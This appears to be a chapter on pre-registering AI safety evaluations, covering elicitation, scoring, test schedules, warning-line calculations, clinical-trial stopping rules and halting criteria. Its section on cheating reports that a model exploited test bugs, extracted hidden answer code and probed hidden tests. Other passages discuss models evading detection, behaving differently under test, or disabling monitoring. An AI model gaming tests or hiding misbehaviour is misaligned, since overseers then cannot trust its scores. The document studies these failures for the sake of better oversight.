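A developer can easily get a reassuring score by making too little effort to draw out what the model can do. The plan should therefore fix the number of attempts at each task, the tools, the computing time, any fine-tuning and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, commits the company to using its strongest system settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower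 bound on the model's abilities.

ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) preserves Anthropic's admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. With a written list of techniques, staff could have caught the omission before running the tests.

The plan should next define what counts as success, who or what grades the answers, and how several attempts combine into one score. If another AI model does the grading, the plan should include that model's version and instructions. It should also specify how to handle runs that crash, time out, end in a refusal or produce an answer the grader cannot read.

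The plan should tie each threshold to a decision. METR quotes two such rules from xAI, which planned to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. These rules are unusually clear, but xAI helped write the biology and chemistry questions and could make the first rule easier to meet by changing them. A developer should also state whether crossing a threshold halts training, internal use or release, and what it will do if the test gives no usable result.

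The last part of the plan deals with changes. Staff may need to restart a crashed run without asking anyone, but replacing a test should require a formal amendment. The developer records every departure from the plan in a deviation log, with the date and the reason, even when it did not affect the result.

### When a model cheats

METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how much a scoring rule can matter. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of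 cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold.

The estimate of the model's ability depended mostly on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

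Each treatment can be defended. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Discarding the run avoids that judgement, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval was so wide. Counting the run as a success gives a model the same credit for finding the answer key as for solving the problem.

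Suppose a developer had promised to withhold any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the first treatment and fail under the other two. If staff chose the treatment after seeing the three figures, they would in effect be choosing whether to release the model. METR had a standard method but still published all three figures.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was sensible, but a developer should name its fallback evidence in the plan. Otherwise, if the main test proves unreliable, it can choose whichever evidence looks most favorable.

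How to score a run in which the model cheats depends on the risk being tested. In a cyber test, a model that breaks into the grading system has shown hacking skill, so the cautious choice is to count the run as a success. In a test of whether a model can do AI research, it may be reasonable to count cheating as failure, provided the developer also reports how often it happened. The plan should also specify the exact wording of the instructions, because METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

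A low rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests may be hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. A developer that plans to treat a low number of incidents as a pass should therefore specify what else it will check.

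### When to test

Developers use four main kinds of trigger for an evaluation. The most common in discussions of training is computing power, because models generally become more capable as developers use more of it. Some companies count effective compute, which also includes gains from better methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

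Tests scheduled by calendar time can catch improvements that tests scheduled by computing power miss, because testers find better prompts and tools for a model after its training has ended. An old low score can therefore become misleading. A developer can also test at the end of each training stage. According to METR, Google DeepMind may do this after pretraining or later training. Outsiders can check this schedule easily, but a model may change a great deal within one long stage of reinforcement learning. The fourth trigger is a change of access. For example, OpenAI's framework may require a new assessment when the company lets customers fine-tune an existing model or releases its weights. Access also changes when staff first connect a model to the internet. EU rules add other triggers.

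Each kind of trigger has gaps, so the safest schedule combines them and requires a test at whichever comes first. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

Anthropic has changed its evaluation schedule repeatedly. The changelog in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists nine versions since September 2023. The original policy called for evaluations every three months and a sixfold scaling buffer, meaning that tests should give a warning well before a model became dangerous. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic later acknowledged finishing one round of evaluations three days late and said its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. The three-day delay hardly matters, but Anthropic could measure it only because it had committed to an interval.

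By version 2.2, in May 2025, the time limit had doubled to six months. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment, then run a full evaluation if effective compute had grown at least fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full evaluation at any time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, introduced a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, and internal ones when the company determines they could pose significant additional risks. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic states that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. Anyone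 can check whether a report appeared on time, but the dates of two reports do not show how much a model in training grew between tests.

### Setting the warning line

The schedule determines how early a developer has to act. Suppose a developer has set a limit of 50% success on a cyber test, and its past models gained about 6 percentage points each time training compute doubled. It also allows 10 points for better elicitation, in case someone later finds prompts or tools that raise the model's score above what the developer's testers achieved.

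If the developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute, the model goes through two doublings between tests and can gain 12 points. The warning line is therefore 50 − 12 − 10 = 28%. If it tests at every doubling, the model can gain only 6 points between tests, and the line rises to 50 − 6 − 10 = 34%. In general:

warning line = limit − (points per doubling × log₂ of the compute ratio between tests) − elicitation allowance

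A sixfold interval, which is about 2.6 doublings, would put the line at roughly 24.5%.

Suppose the first checkpoint scores 20%. If the developer tests after each fourfold increase in compute, the next checkpoint scores 32%, which is above 28%, and the developer has to act. If it tests at every doubling, the next three score 26%, 32% and 38%. It then acts after an eightfold increase instead of a fourfold one, but it has to run more tests.

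The developer has to choose the line and the schedule together. If it tested at every fourfold increase but used the 34% line, it would let training continue at 32%. By the next test the model would score 44%, and with another 10 points from better elicitation its real success rate would be 54%, already past the limit.

The assumed rise of 6 points per doubling is the least certain number here. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can reliably predict how much compute separates an early warning sign from the dangerous ability, or be sure that the sign will come first. If scores rose by 12 points per doubling, the warning line under the fourfold schedule would have to be 16%. The plan should therefore require the developer to recalculate the line and test sooner if scores rise faster than assumed.

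The calculation also assumes that training pauses until the results are in. If training continues during testing, the developer has to count the compute used in that time as part of the interval. A score from a limited number of tasks is uncertain, so the developer also needs confidence bounds.

### What to publish and what to deposit

A developer can publish much of its plan without helping attackers or competitors. The developer in the example might divide it as follows.

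| Item | Entry in the plan | Public in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Criminals use the model to break into company networks | In outline; specific attack routes confidential |
| Test set | A private set of intrusion tasks, version 2 | Name, size and version only |
| Checkpoints | One at every fourfold increase in compute | Yes, but not the absolute amounts |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters off | Yes |
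| Elicitation | Fixed tools, attempts and computing time | Totals only; ways around safeguards confidential |
| Scoring | Share of tasks completed, graded by a program | Yes |
| Failed runs | Rerun crashes once; count cheating as success and report it separately | Yes |
| Thresholds | Warning line at 28%, limit at 50% | Yes |
| Decisions | At the warning line, add safeguards before training continues; at the limit, halt training | Yes |
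| Changes | Dated amendments and a deviation log | Yes, without hazardous details |

The tasks have to stay private partly because anything published online may end up in a model's training data. But if the developer keeps the confidential parts of the plan to itself, nobody else can tell whether it rewrote them later. It can instead give a sealed copy to a regulator or an outside evaluator, who records the date and opens the copy under agreed conditions, such as the model's release or a serious incident. The public then has to trust whoever holds the copy.

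A developer can use a cryptographic hash to prove the plan's date without anyone else holding the plan. A hash function such as SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The developer computes the hash of its finished plan and posts the hash on a dated public registry that the developer cannot edit. Later, it shows the plan to the public or to an auditor, who runs the same procedure. If the strings match, the plan existed in exactly that form on the day the developer posted the hash.

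A developer could exploit this method by posting hashes of five plans with different thresholds and later revealing the most convenient one. To prevent this, the registry should accept one numbered plan per training run, list every amendment, and require the developer to eventually reveal the plan and all its amendments. Outsiders might also guess the contents of a short, predictable plan by hashing every likely version until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

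### How common pre-registration is

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though he gives no count to support this. His own study is an example of what registration can and cannot do. It tested whether models that behave safely in a simple exchange remain safe inside a scaffold. Before collecting data, he registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans.

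He tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One, called ReAct, let the model reason and use simple tools. Another added a second copy of the model as a critic. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the answers. The final analysis covered 60,112 responses.

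Gringras also registered equivalence bounds of ±2 percentage points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. To call a scaffold equivalent to direct use, he required the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within those bounds. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a study is too small.

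ReAct and the critic each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points and passed the test. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, well outside the bounds. The interval for ReAct ran from −1.19 to −0.30, so ReAct would have failed with bounds of 1 point. Anyone who set the bounds after seeing that interval could have chosen whether ReAct passed.

The averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions also changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras tested everyday safety, not dangerous capabilities. Still, a developer that doesn't specify the scaffold or the question format in its plan may be able to choose among very different results.

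How Gringras treated unreadable answers could reverse the direction of a small effect. ReAct lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points when he counted those answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when he excluded them.

Registration did not prevent mistakes, but it let readers see them. The paper's table of deviations has nine entries, four of which Gringras resolved by returning to his registered plan. The others include a configuration error that halved the planned length limit for scaffolded answers, and a sixth model that he added before unblinding the results. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to detect refusals, although he had registered an AI judge. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In a second registered phase, he planned to use new questions but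 reused ones from the main study, and he did not run the registered statistical tests. He therefore presents those results as descriptive.

Reporting standards only partly cover plans made in advance. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a framework of what evaluators should document. It includes pre-registering the design and, before the tests run, documenting the protocol, scoring, baselines, and checks for contamination and gaming. But the researchers left pre-run commitments out of the online tool they built from the framework. The tool gathers what evaluators have already published, and they thought asking for unpublished information would discourage people from using it. They leave those commitments to separate pre-registration systems.

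Even basic information about completed tests is often missing. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, evaluators omitted at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. Most of the tests were not safety tests, so the figure is only indirect evidence about safety evaluations.

Academic papers have a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a pre-registered audit of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law, found that only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the date of the evaluation. Without that date, a reader cannot tell whether a plan was written before the results, even if the plan is dated.

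### Keeping a plan up to date

An evaluation plan for one training run has to look ahead only as far as the end of that run. Developers can still object that AI changes too fast to write the plan before training. A test that looks difficult when training starts may be too easy a few months later, and new tools may make the original elicitation methods obsolete. Anthropic gives a version of this argument when it declines to specify its decisive evaluations far ahead. The argument is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a policy meant to last for years, but it is weaker against a plan for a single run.

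The developer can also amend the plan during training. Each amendment should list the date, the reason, and the relevant results that staff had already seen. If the developer replaces a test before seeing any of its results, readers have little reason to suspect it of avoiding a bad score. If the developer discovers a flaw only after seeing the scores, it can still change the test if it labels the new one as unplanned, as CONSORT requires.

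Gringras had to make such a change after discovering that the 500 questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy actually tested factual knowledge about AI. He registered an addendum with a different set. He had already begun collecting data with the original questions, which makes the correction less convincing than one made at the start. But he kept those questions as a comparison and reported the results for both sets, so readers can judge the change.

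A developer could also use amendments to escape an inconvenient plan, because staff who watch a model improve every day may guess that it is about to cross a line before anyone runs the official test. A developer should be free to tighten its plan at once but should need an outside reviewer's agreement to loosen it. In the cyber example, it could lower the 28% warning line on the day it found a better elicitation method. To raise the line to 34%, it would have to show the reviewer that it had started testing at every doubling.

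## Statistical rules for repeated evaluations

A developer with a warning line of 28% will test several checkpoints against it, and may test some more than once. Each additional test raises the chance that at least one result is due to luck. Clinical trial statisticians have known how to control this problem for decades, but an AI developer has to change their methods' assumptions that the treatment stays the same and that the main danger is claiming a benefit that doesn't exist.

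### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a drug does nothing. Investigators compare the patients who took it with those who didn't and calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. If they calculate it once, at the end of the trial, and claim an effect only when p is below 0.05, they have a 5% chance of being wrong.

Suppose researchers check a trial's results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. The chance of a false claim rises to about 14%. Even two looks raise it to 8%. With five separate trials it would be 23%. The increase is smaller in a single trial because each look includes all the earlier patients, so its result tends to be similar to the previous one. But stopping early can make a chance result final when data from later patients might have cancelled it out.

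If investigators could keep checking their data forever, they would eventually find a "significant" effect of any useless drug. The 2024 paper *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* shows that a test with no limit on its length cannot keep a constant threshold for significance. The threshold has to become stricter as the number of checks grows.

### Three sets of boundaries

A trial with several looks therefore needs stricter thresholds, called stopping boundaries, to keep the overall chance of a false claim near 5%. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-values that three well-known methods require in a trial with five looks.

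| Look | Pocock (1977) | O'Brien–Fleming (1979) | Haybittle–Peto (1971) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

Pocock's method uses the same significance threshold at every analysis, which makes early stopping fairly easy. But a trial that finishes with p = 0.03 has failed, even though the same data would have counted as significant if there had been no interim analyses. Many clinicians find that hard to accept.

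The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes early stopping almost impossible and leaves the last threshold close to the usual 0.05. At look k of five, the z-score (the number of standard errors between the result and no effect) has to exceed about 2.04 × √(5/k), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Haybittle–Peto is simpler but slightly loose, since its five thresholds add up to 5.4% rather than 5%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, most trial statisticians came to favour these two cautious methods only in the late 1990s or early 2000s.

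All three assume that investigators know how many looks they will take. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction by treating the 5% as a budget. The investigators choose a function in advance that states how much of the budget they may have spent by the time any given fraction t of the data is in. An O'Brien–Fleming type of function, for a total error of α, is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.96 when α is 5%. Halfway through the trial, this allows 0.56 percentage points of the 5 to have been spent. A Pocock type of function, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), allows 3.1. Investigators can then add or move a look without breaking the rule, as *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains, provided they fixed the function beforehand. They must not choose the timing because of the results they have seen.

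### The Women's Health Initiative

In the 1990s, many doctors believed that hormones protected women from heart disease after menopause. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US government study, tested this by giving 16,608 women either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the study's statisticians wrote the stopping rules. They made up possible results and asked the members of the data monitoring committee, the independent experts who would review the real ones, whether they would stop the trial in each case. They then based the rules on the members' answers.

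The statisticians used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for 15 planned interim looks, with an overall error rate of 5% for benefit and 10% for harm. They accepted a higher chance of a false alarm about harm because the volunteers were healthy. Breast cancer, the harm they most expected, had its own boundary. Seven other outcomes had stricter boundaries, because testing seven outcomes also raises the chance of a false alarm. The committee would consider stopping for harm only if a global index, which counted each woman's first serious event, pointed towards overall harm.

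By the tenth look, in early 2002, the z-scores were as follows, with negative numbers indicating harm.

| Outcome | Boundary | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (benefit) | Above 2.68 | −1.23 |
| Breast cancer (harm) | Below −2.32 | −3.19 |
| Stroke (harm) | Below −3.25 | −2.33 |
| Global index (harm) | Below −1.00 | −1.62 |

The statisticians repeated the analysis with two more months of data, and the breast cancer result, −2.92, was still over the boundary. On 31 May the committee recommended stopping, and the sponsor agreed. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports that the hormones had caused about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer per 10,000 women per year.

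The breast cancer score crossed the boundary only because the test gave little weight to early cases. The planners had chosen this weighting before the trial because they assumed that hormones take years to affect disease. Without it, the score was −2.05, which did not reach the boundary. The assumption was wrong for heart disease and stroke, where harm appeared early and the weighted test was slow to detect it. The committee asked for unweighted scores as well but kept the original test. It also had the investigators warn participants in 2000 and 2001 that the risks of heart disease and stroke had risen, without giving them figures.

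A parallel trial of estrogen alone ended in 2004 although no result had crossed a stopping boundary. The test statistic for stroke was −2.54, and the boundary was −2.79. The committee could not agree on whether to stop, and the sponsor ended the trial after a separate group reviewed the results. Anderson and colleagues regard boundaries as a guide for the committee's judgement, and think that writing them down makes any departure easier to assess.

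### Do trials that stop early exaggerate?

Investigators who stop a trial because a treatment looks good tend to stop when luck has made it look better than it is. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was, on average, 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment cut deaths by 20% in the other trials, it would typically appear to cut them by 43% in the stopped ones. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule did not reduce it once the researchers accounted for the number of events.

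Several statisticians objected in letters to *JAMA*. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) argued that the researchers had sorted the trials by their results and then reported that the results differed. Even if every trial were unbiased, those with the luckiest data would stop early and the rest would not. Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued similarly, and both groups denied that early stopping causes substantial bias. Goodman's group added that leaving out the stopped trials would bias any overall estimate, because the remaining trials would be the less lucky ones. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate the treatment effect, but preferred to correct the estimate instead of keeping patients on an inferior treatment to get a more precise one.

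Bassler and colleagues replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they included the stopped trials in the comparison. The critics are probably right that 0.71 overstates the problem. But a doctor who has read only the stopped trial can't weigh it against trials with less favorable results, so its estimate is still likely to be too high.

The same thing happens to AI scores. If a developer clears a checkpoint because it scored below the threshold, that score will on average be lower than the model's true rate. If the developer halts because of a high score, a repeat test will tend to give a lower one, as happened with the breast cancer figure, so the drop is poor evidence that the alarm was false.

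### What drug regulators want fixed in advance

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators. Under its 1998 E9 guideline, sponsors have to state the schedule of interim analyses, or what will determine it, before the first one. They also have to state the stopping guidelines and their statistical properties. If they do an unplanned analysis, they should explain in the final report why they needed it.

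A newer guideline, E20, covers adaptive trials, in which investigators plan before the trial how they may change the design in response to interim data, for example by dropping a dose. pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* lists control of false positives, sound estimates of the effect and protection of the trial's integrity among the guideline's principles. ICH endorsed the draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, on 25 June 2025, and the European comment period closed that November. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies objected that E20 would make them justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than an ordinary one. In August 2026, the European Medicines Agency's page on E20 still carried the request for comments, so the guideline was apparently still a draft.

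### Why trial boundaries do not fit a series of checkpoints

A developer cannot pool results from successive checkpoints, since each is a different model. If one checkpoint completes 20 of 100 cyber tasks and the next completes 32, the pooled rate of 26% matches neither checkpoint and falls below the 28% threshold, even though the second checkpoint exceeds it.

Copying a trial boundary would also make it too hard to halt. If a developer applied O'Brien–Fleming to five checkpoints, each tested on 100 tasks, it would halt at the first checkpoint only if the model completed about 50 tasks. By then the model would already be at the 50% limit that the warning line is meant to keep it from reaching. A strict early threshold makes sense in a trial because stopping too soon wastes the trial, but in AI development continuing too long is usually the greater danger.

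The developer should therefore assume that the model is at or above the line until the test shows otherwise. The error to control is then a false all-clear, in which a model passes although its true rate is too high. A false alarm wastes money and time, but further testing can correct it, whereas a false all-clear gives nobody a reason to test again.

Testing more checkpoints increases false alarms. A model with a true rate of 20% has about a 2% chance of scoring above 28 on 100 tasks in a single test, and about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in five tests. A developer can reasonably accept that risk, as the Women's Health Initiative accepted a 10% error rate for harm.

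### Retesting until the model passes

Now take a checkpoint with a true rate of 35%, well over the line. On 100 tasks it would average 35 successes, but it would score 28 or fewer about 8.5% of the time. If the developer can run the test five times and count the best result, the chance of a pass rises to

1 − (1 − 0.085)⁵ ≈ 36%

This can happen without dishonesty, because staff may find a plausible fault in each failed run and never look for one in the run that passes. If the developer instead counts all five runs together, the same model has less than a 0.1% chance of averaging 28% or below. The developer can pool the results here because each run tests the same checkpoint.

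Even in a single evaluation, a score of 28 out of 100 does not show that a model's true success rate is below 28%, since a model with a true rate of exactly 28% would score 28 or lower about half the time. To show it with 95% confidence, the developer should require a score of 20 or lower, which such a model would get 4.4% of the time. It would score 21 or lower 7.1% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

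If any one of five attempts may count, a threshold of 20 is no longer strict enough, because the chance of a false all-clear rises to about 20%. Each attempt would then need a threshold of 17.

| Rule for 100 tasks | Chance that a model at 28% passes | Chance that a model at 20% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer, one attempt | 4.4% | 56% |
| 20 or fewer, best of five | 20% | 98% |
| 17 or fewer, best of five | 3.7% | 79% |

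The rule in the last row wastes data. Its five attempts use 500 tasks in total. A single planned test of all 500 could allow 123 successes (24.6%) with the same confidence, and a model with a 20% success rate would pass it more than 99% of the time. A developer that finds the one-attempt rule too harsh on safe models should run a larger test instead of allowing retries.

Error spending can also be adapted to AI evaluations. A developer that tests five checkpoints at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false all-clear at each dangerous one, so the chance of at least one false all-clear can approach 23%. To hold the total to 5%, it could allow 1% per checkpoint, which again gives a bar of 17 out of 100. It might allow even less for the test before release, because no later checkpoint will catch a mistake there. The O'Brien-Fleming design instead allows most of the error at the last look.

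### Behaviour too rare to see

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, such as a model disabling its own monitoring. If testers see no such failure in n independent runs, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 incidents a day at a company that starts 10,000 runs daily. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

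A single incident in 300 runs weakens the result considerably, raising the bound to about 1.6%, so a developer gains a lot by finding a reason to exclude it. The plan has to specify beforehand what would justify an exclusion.

The runs are rarely independent, either. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario. The 300 runs then provide little more information about new scenarios than ten runs would, and ten runs without a failure leave a failure rate of 26% plausible. A result of zero failures is hard to interpret unless the developer reports the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

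Evaluators also cannot add up clean runs from successive checkpoints. Five checkpoints with 300 clean runs each do not establish a bound of 0.2% for the last checkpoint, because the training that produced it may have introduced the behaviour.

### Methods that allow stopping at any time

Dangerous capability tests can be slow and expensive, so testers may want to watch the results arrive and stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary statistical test, that would bring back the problem of repeated looks. Anytime-valid methods remain correct whenever the testers stop, even if the results prompt them to stop.

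Many of these methods use e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore evidence against the hypothesis at the 5% level.

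In the cyber example, the hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at least 28%. Before starting, the developer picks a lower rate to bet on, say 15%. It then draws tasks at random and updates the $1 after each one:

- if the model fails, multiply by 0.85 / 0.72, or about 1.18
- if the model succeeds, multiply by 0.15 / 0.28, or about 0.54

For a model at exactly 28%, the average multiplier is 0.28 × (0.15 / 0.28) + 0.72 × (0.85 / 0.72) = 0.15 + 0.85 = 1, so the bet is fair. For a more capable model, the gambler loses on average.

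If the model fails the first 19 tasks, the stake reaches $23 and the developer can stop testing and clear the model. Clearing a model whose true success rate is 15% would take roughly 65 tasks on average. The developer can also keep adding tasks after a disappointing start, as long as every result stays in the calculation. But the option to stop early makes the test stricter for a model whose stake has not reached $20 before the hundredth task. It then needs 17 or fewer successes to pass, compared with 20 or fewer in a fixed-length test.

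A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval estimate after every task, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only at one sample size chosen beforehand.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, mainly to reduce the amount of testing. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses results from earlier models to predict how a new one will answer, and then chooses which questions to ask. It aims to produce a confidence sequence that remains valid even if the predictions are poor. *CELEUS* (2026) builds its intervals from e-values and divides the permitted error into two parts, one for the risk of stopping at any time and one for the difference between the available test questions and the wider population they came from. Safety testers also need the second part, because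 attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks the developer tested.

These methods still assume that the quantity being estimated stays fixed, so the developer has to start again with $1 at each new checkpoint. If it wants a guarantee for the whole training run, it also has to divide the total allowed error among the checkpoints.

### What statistics cannot repair

These calculations cover only errors due to chance, which is often not the largest source of error. If testers give a model poor tools, it may complete 20% of the tasks when a skilled attacker could get it to complete 40%. Testing it on 10,000 tasks would narrow the 95% interval to less than one point on either side of 20%, but the interval would still be far below 40%. The 10-point elicitation allowance in the warning line is a guess at the size of this error, and rerunning the tests will not improve that guess.

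A precise result may also describe the wrong population. Most women in the Women's Health Initiative began taking hormones long after menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that later analyses suggested a different balance of risks for women who start sooner. The trial's stopping boundaries could not have revealed this difference. A cyber test built from known types of network has the same weakness if attackers use the model on something else. Testers can reduce this weakness by drawing tasks from more varied sources, but only if they know what the test leaves out.

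If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, 300 clean runs put an upper bound of 1% on its rate of misbehaviour only in tests. More runs in the same environment would not bound the rate elsewhere. The developer needs another kind of evidence, such as monitoring records from ordinary internal use.

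## Criteria for halting, proceeding and resuming

In the running example, the developer promised to add safeguards before continuing training if a checkpoint crossed the 28% warning line. It didn't specify which safeguards, how soon training had to stop, or who would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Honest employees could therefore disagree about whether the company had kept its promise, and outsiders could not settle the disagreement.

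### The parts of a criterion

A complete criterion has five parts: a trigger, the activity to stop, a deadline for stopping it, a decision-maker, and the evidence needed to resume. If the developer leaves out any of them, nobody can check the commitment.

A developer that promises to pause "if the risk becomes unacceptable" can always maintain that the risk is still acceptable, because the promise has no definite trigger. If the promise doesn't say which activity must stop, the developer can postpone a release and call that a pause while it continues training the model and staff continue using it. If the promise sets no time limit, a developer that is still discussing a bad result six weeks later has not broken it. If no one in particular has to decide, training can continue by default after the safety team recommends a halt, because the research team can wait for an executive to confirm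 it.

Developers most easily forget to specify what evidence they would need to resume. A company that promises only to pause could keep its promise by stopping for a weekend, then restart with the same model and safeguards.

The idea of such commitments is a few years old. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed several promising practices, including setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific protections at each threshold, and being prepared to pause if those protections were missing. These practices cover the trigger for a pause and a condition for resuming, but not the time limit or the decision-maker.

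### Clinical holds and the Rennes trial

Under 21 CFR 312.42, the FDA can stop a drug trial by imposing a clinical hold if volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are unqualified, if the investigator brochure is misleading, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. The FDA can also hold a later-stage trial whose design clearly cannot meet its objectives.

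Once a running trial is on hold, the sponsor cannot give the drug to new volunteers, and it has to take existing ones off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA can give the order by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. To restart, the sponsor has to correct the problem and send a complete response, which the FDA must answer within 30 days. The sponsor cannot resume until the FDA gives it permission, even if the FDA misses that deadline.

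The trigger is a judgement rather than a number, and experts can disagree about whether a risk is unreasonable. But an outside agency makes that judgement, and the rest of the rule is definite. An AI developer can therefore write a useful criterion for dangers it cannot measure, if it makes the other four parts strict.

A drug trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016 showed the danger of continuing while the facts are unclear. Biotrial, which runs trials for drug makers, was giving healthy volunteers BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial. Six men in one group were taking 50 mg a day. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one of them fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. It stopped dosing later that day, as the first man's condition worsened. He died on 17 January, and some of the others suffered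 neurological damage.

French government inspectors criticised Biotrial for dosing the other volunteers without first checking on the man in hospital or telling them about him so that they could reconsider. They also found that the company did not alert the regulator until 14 January. On the morning of the 11th, nobody knew whether the drug had caused the illness, and Biotrial treated that uncertainty as permission to continue. In 2017, the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline for first trials in people, which now recommends a rule that dosing stops if even one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug might have caused.

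### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI adopted a similar default for its own research in August 2026. In its monitoring system, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

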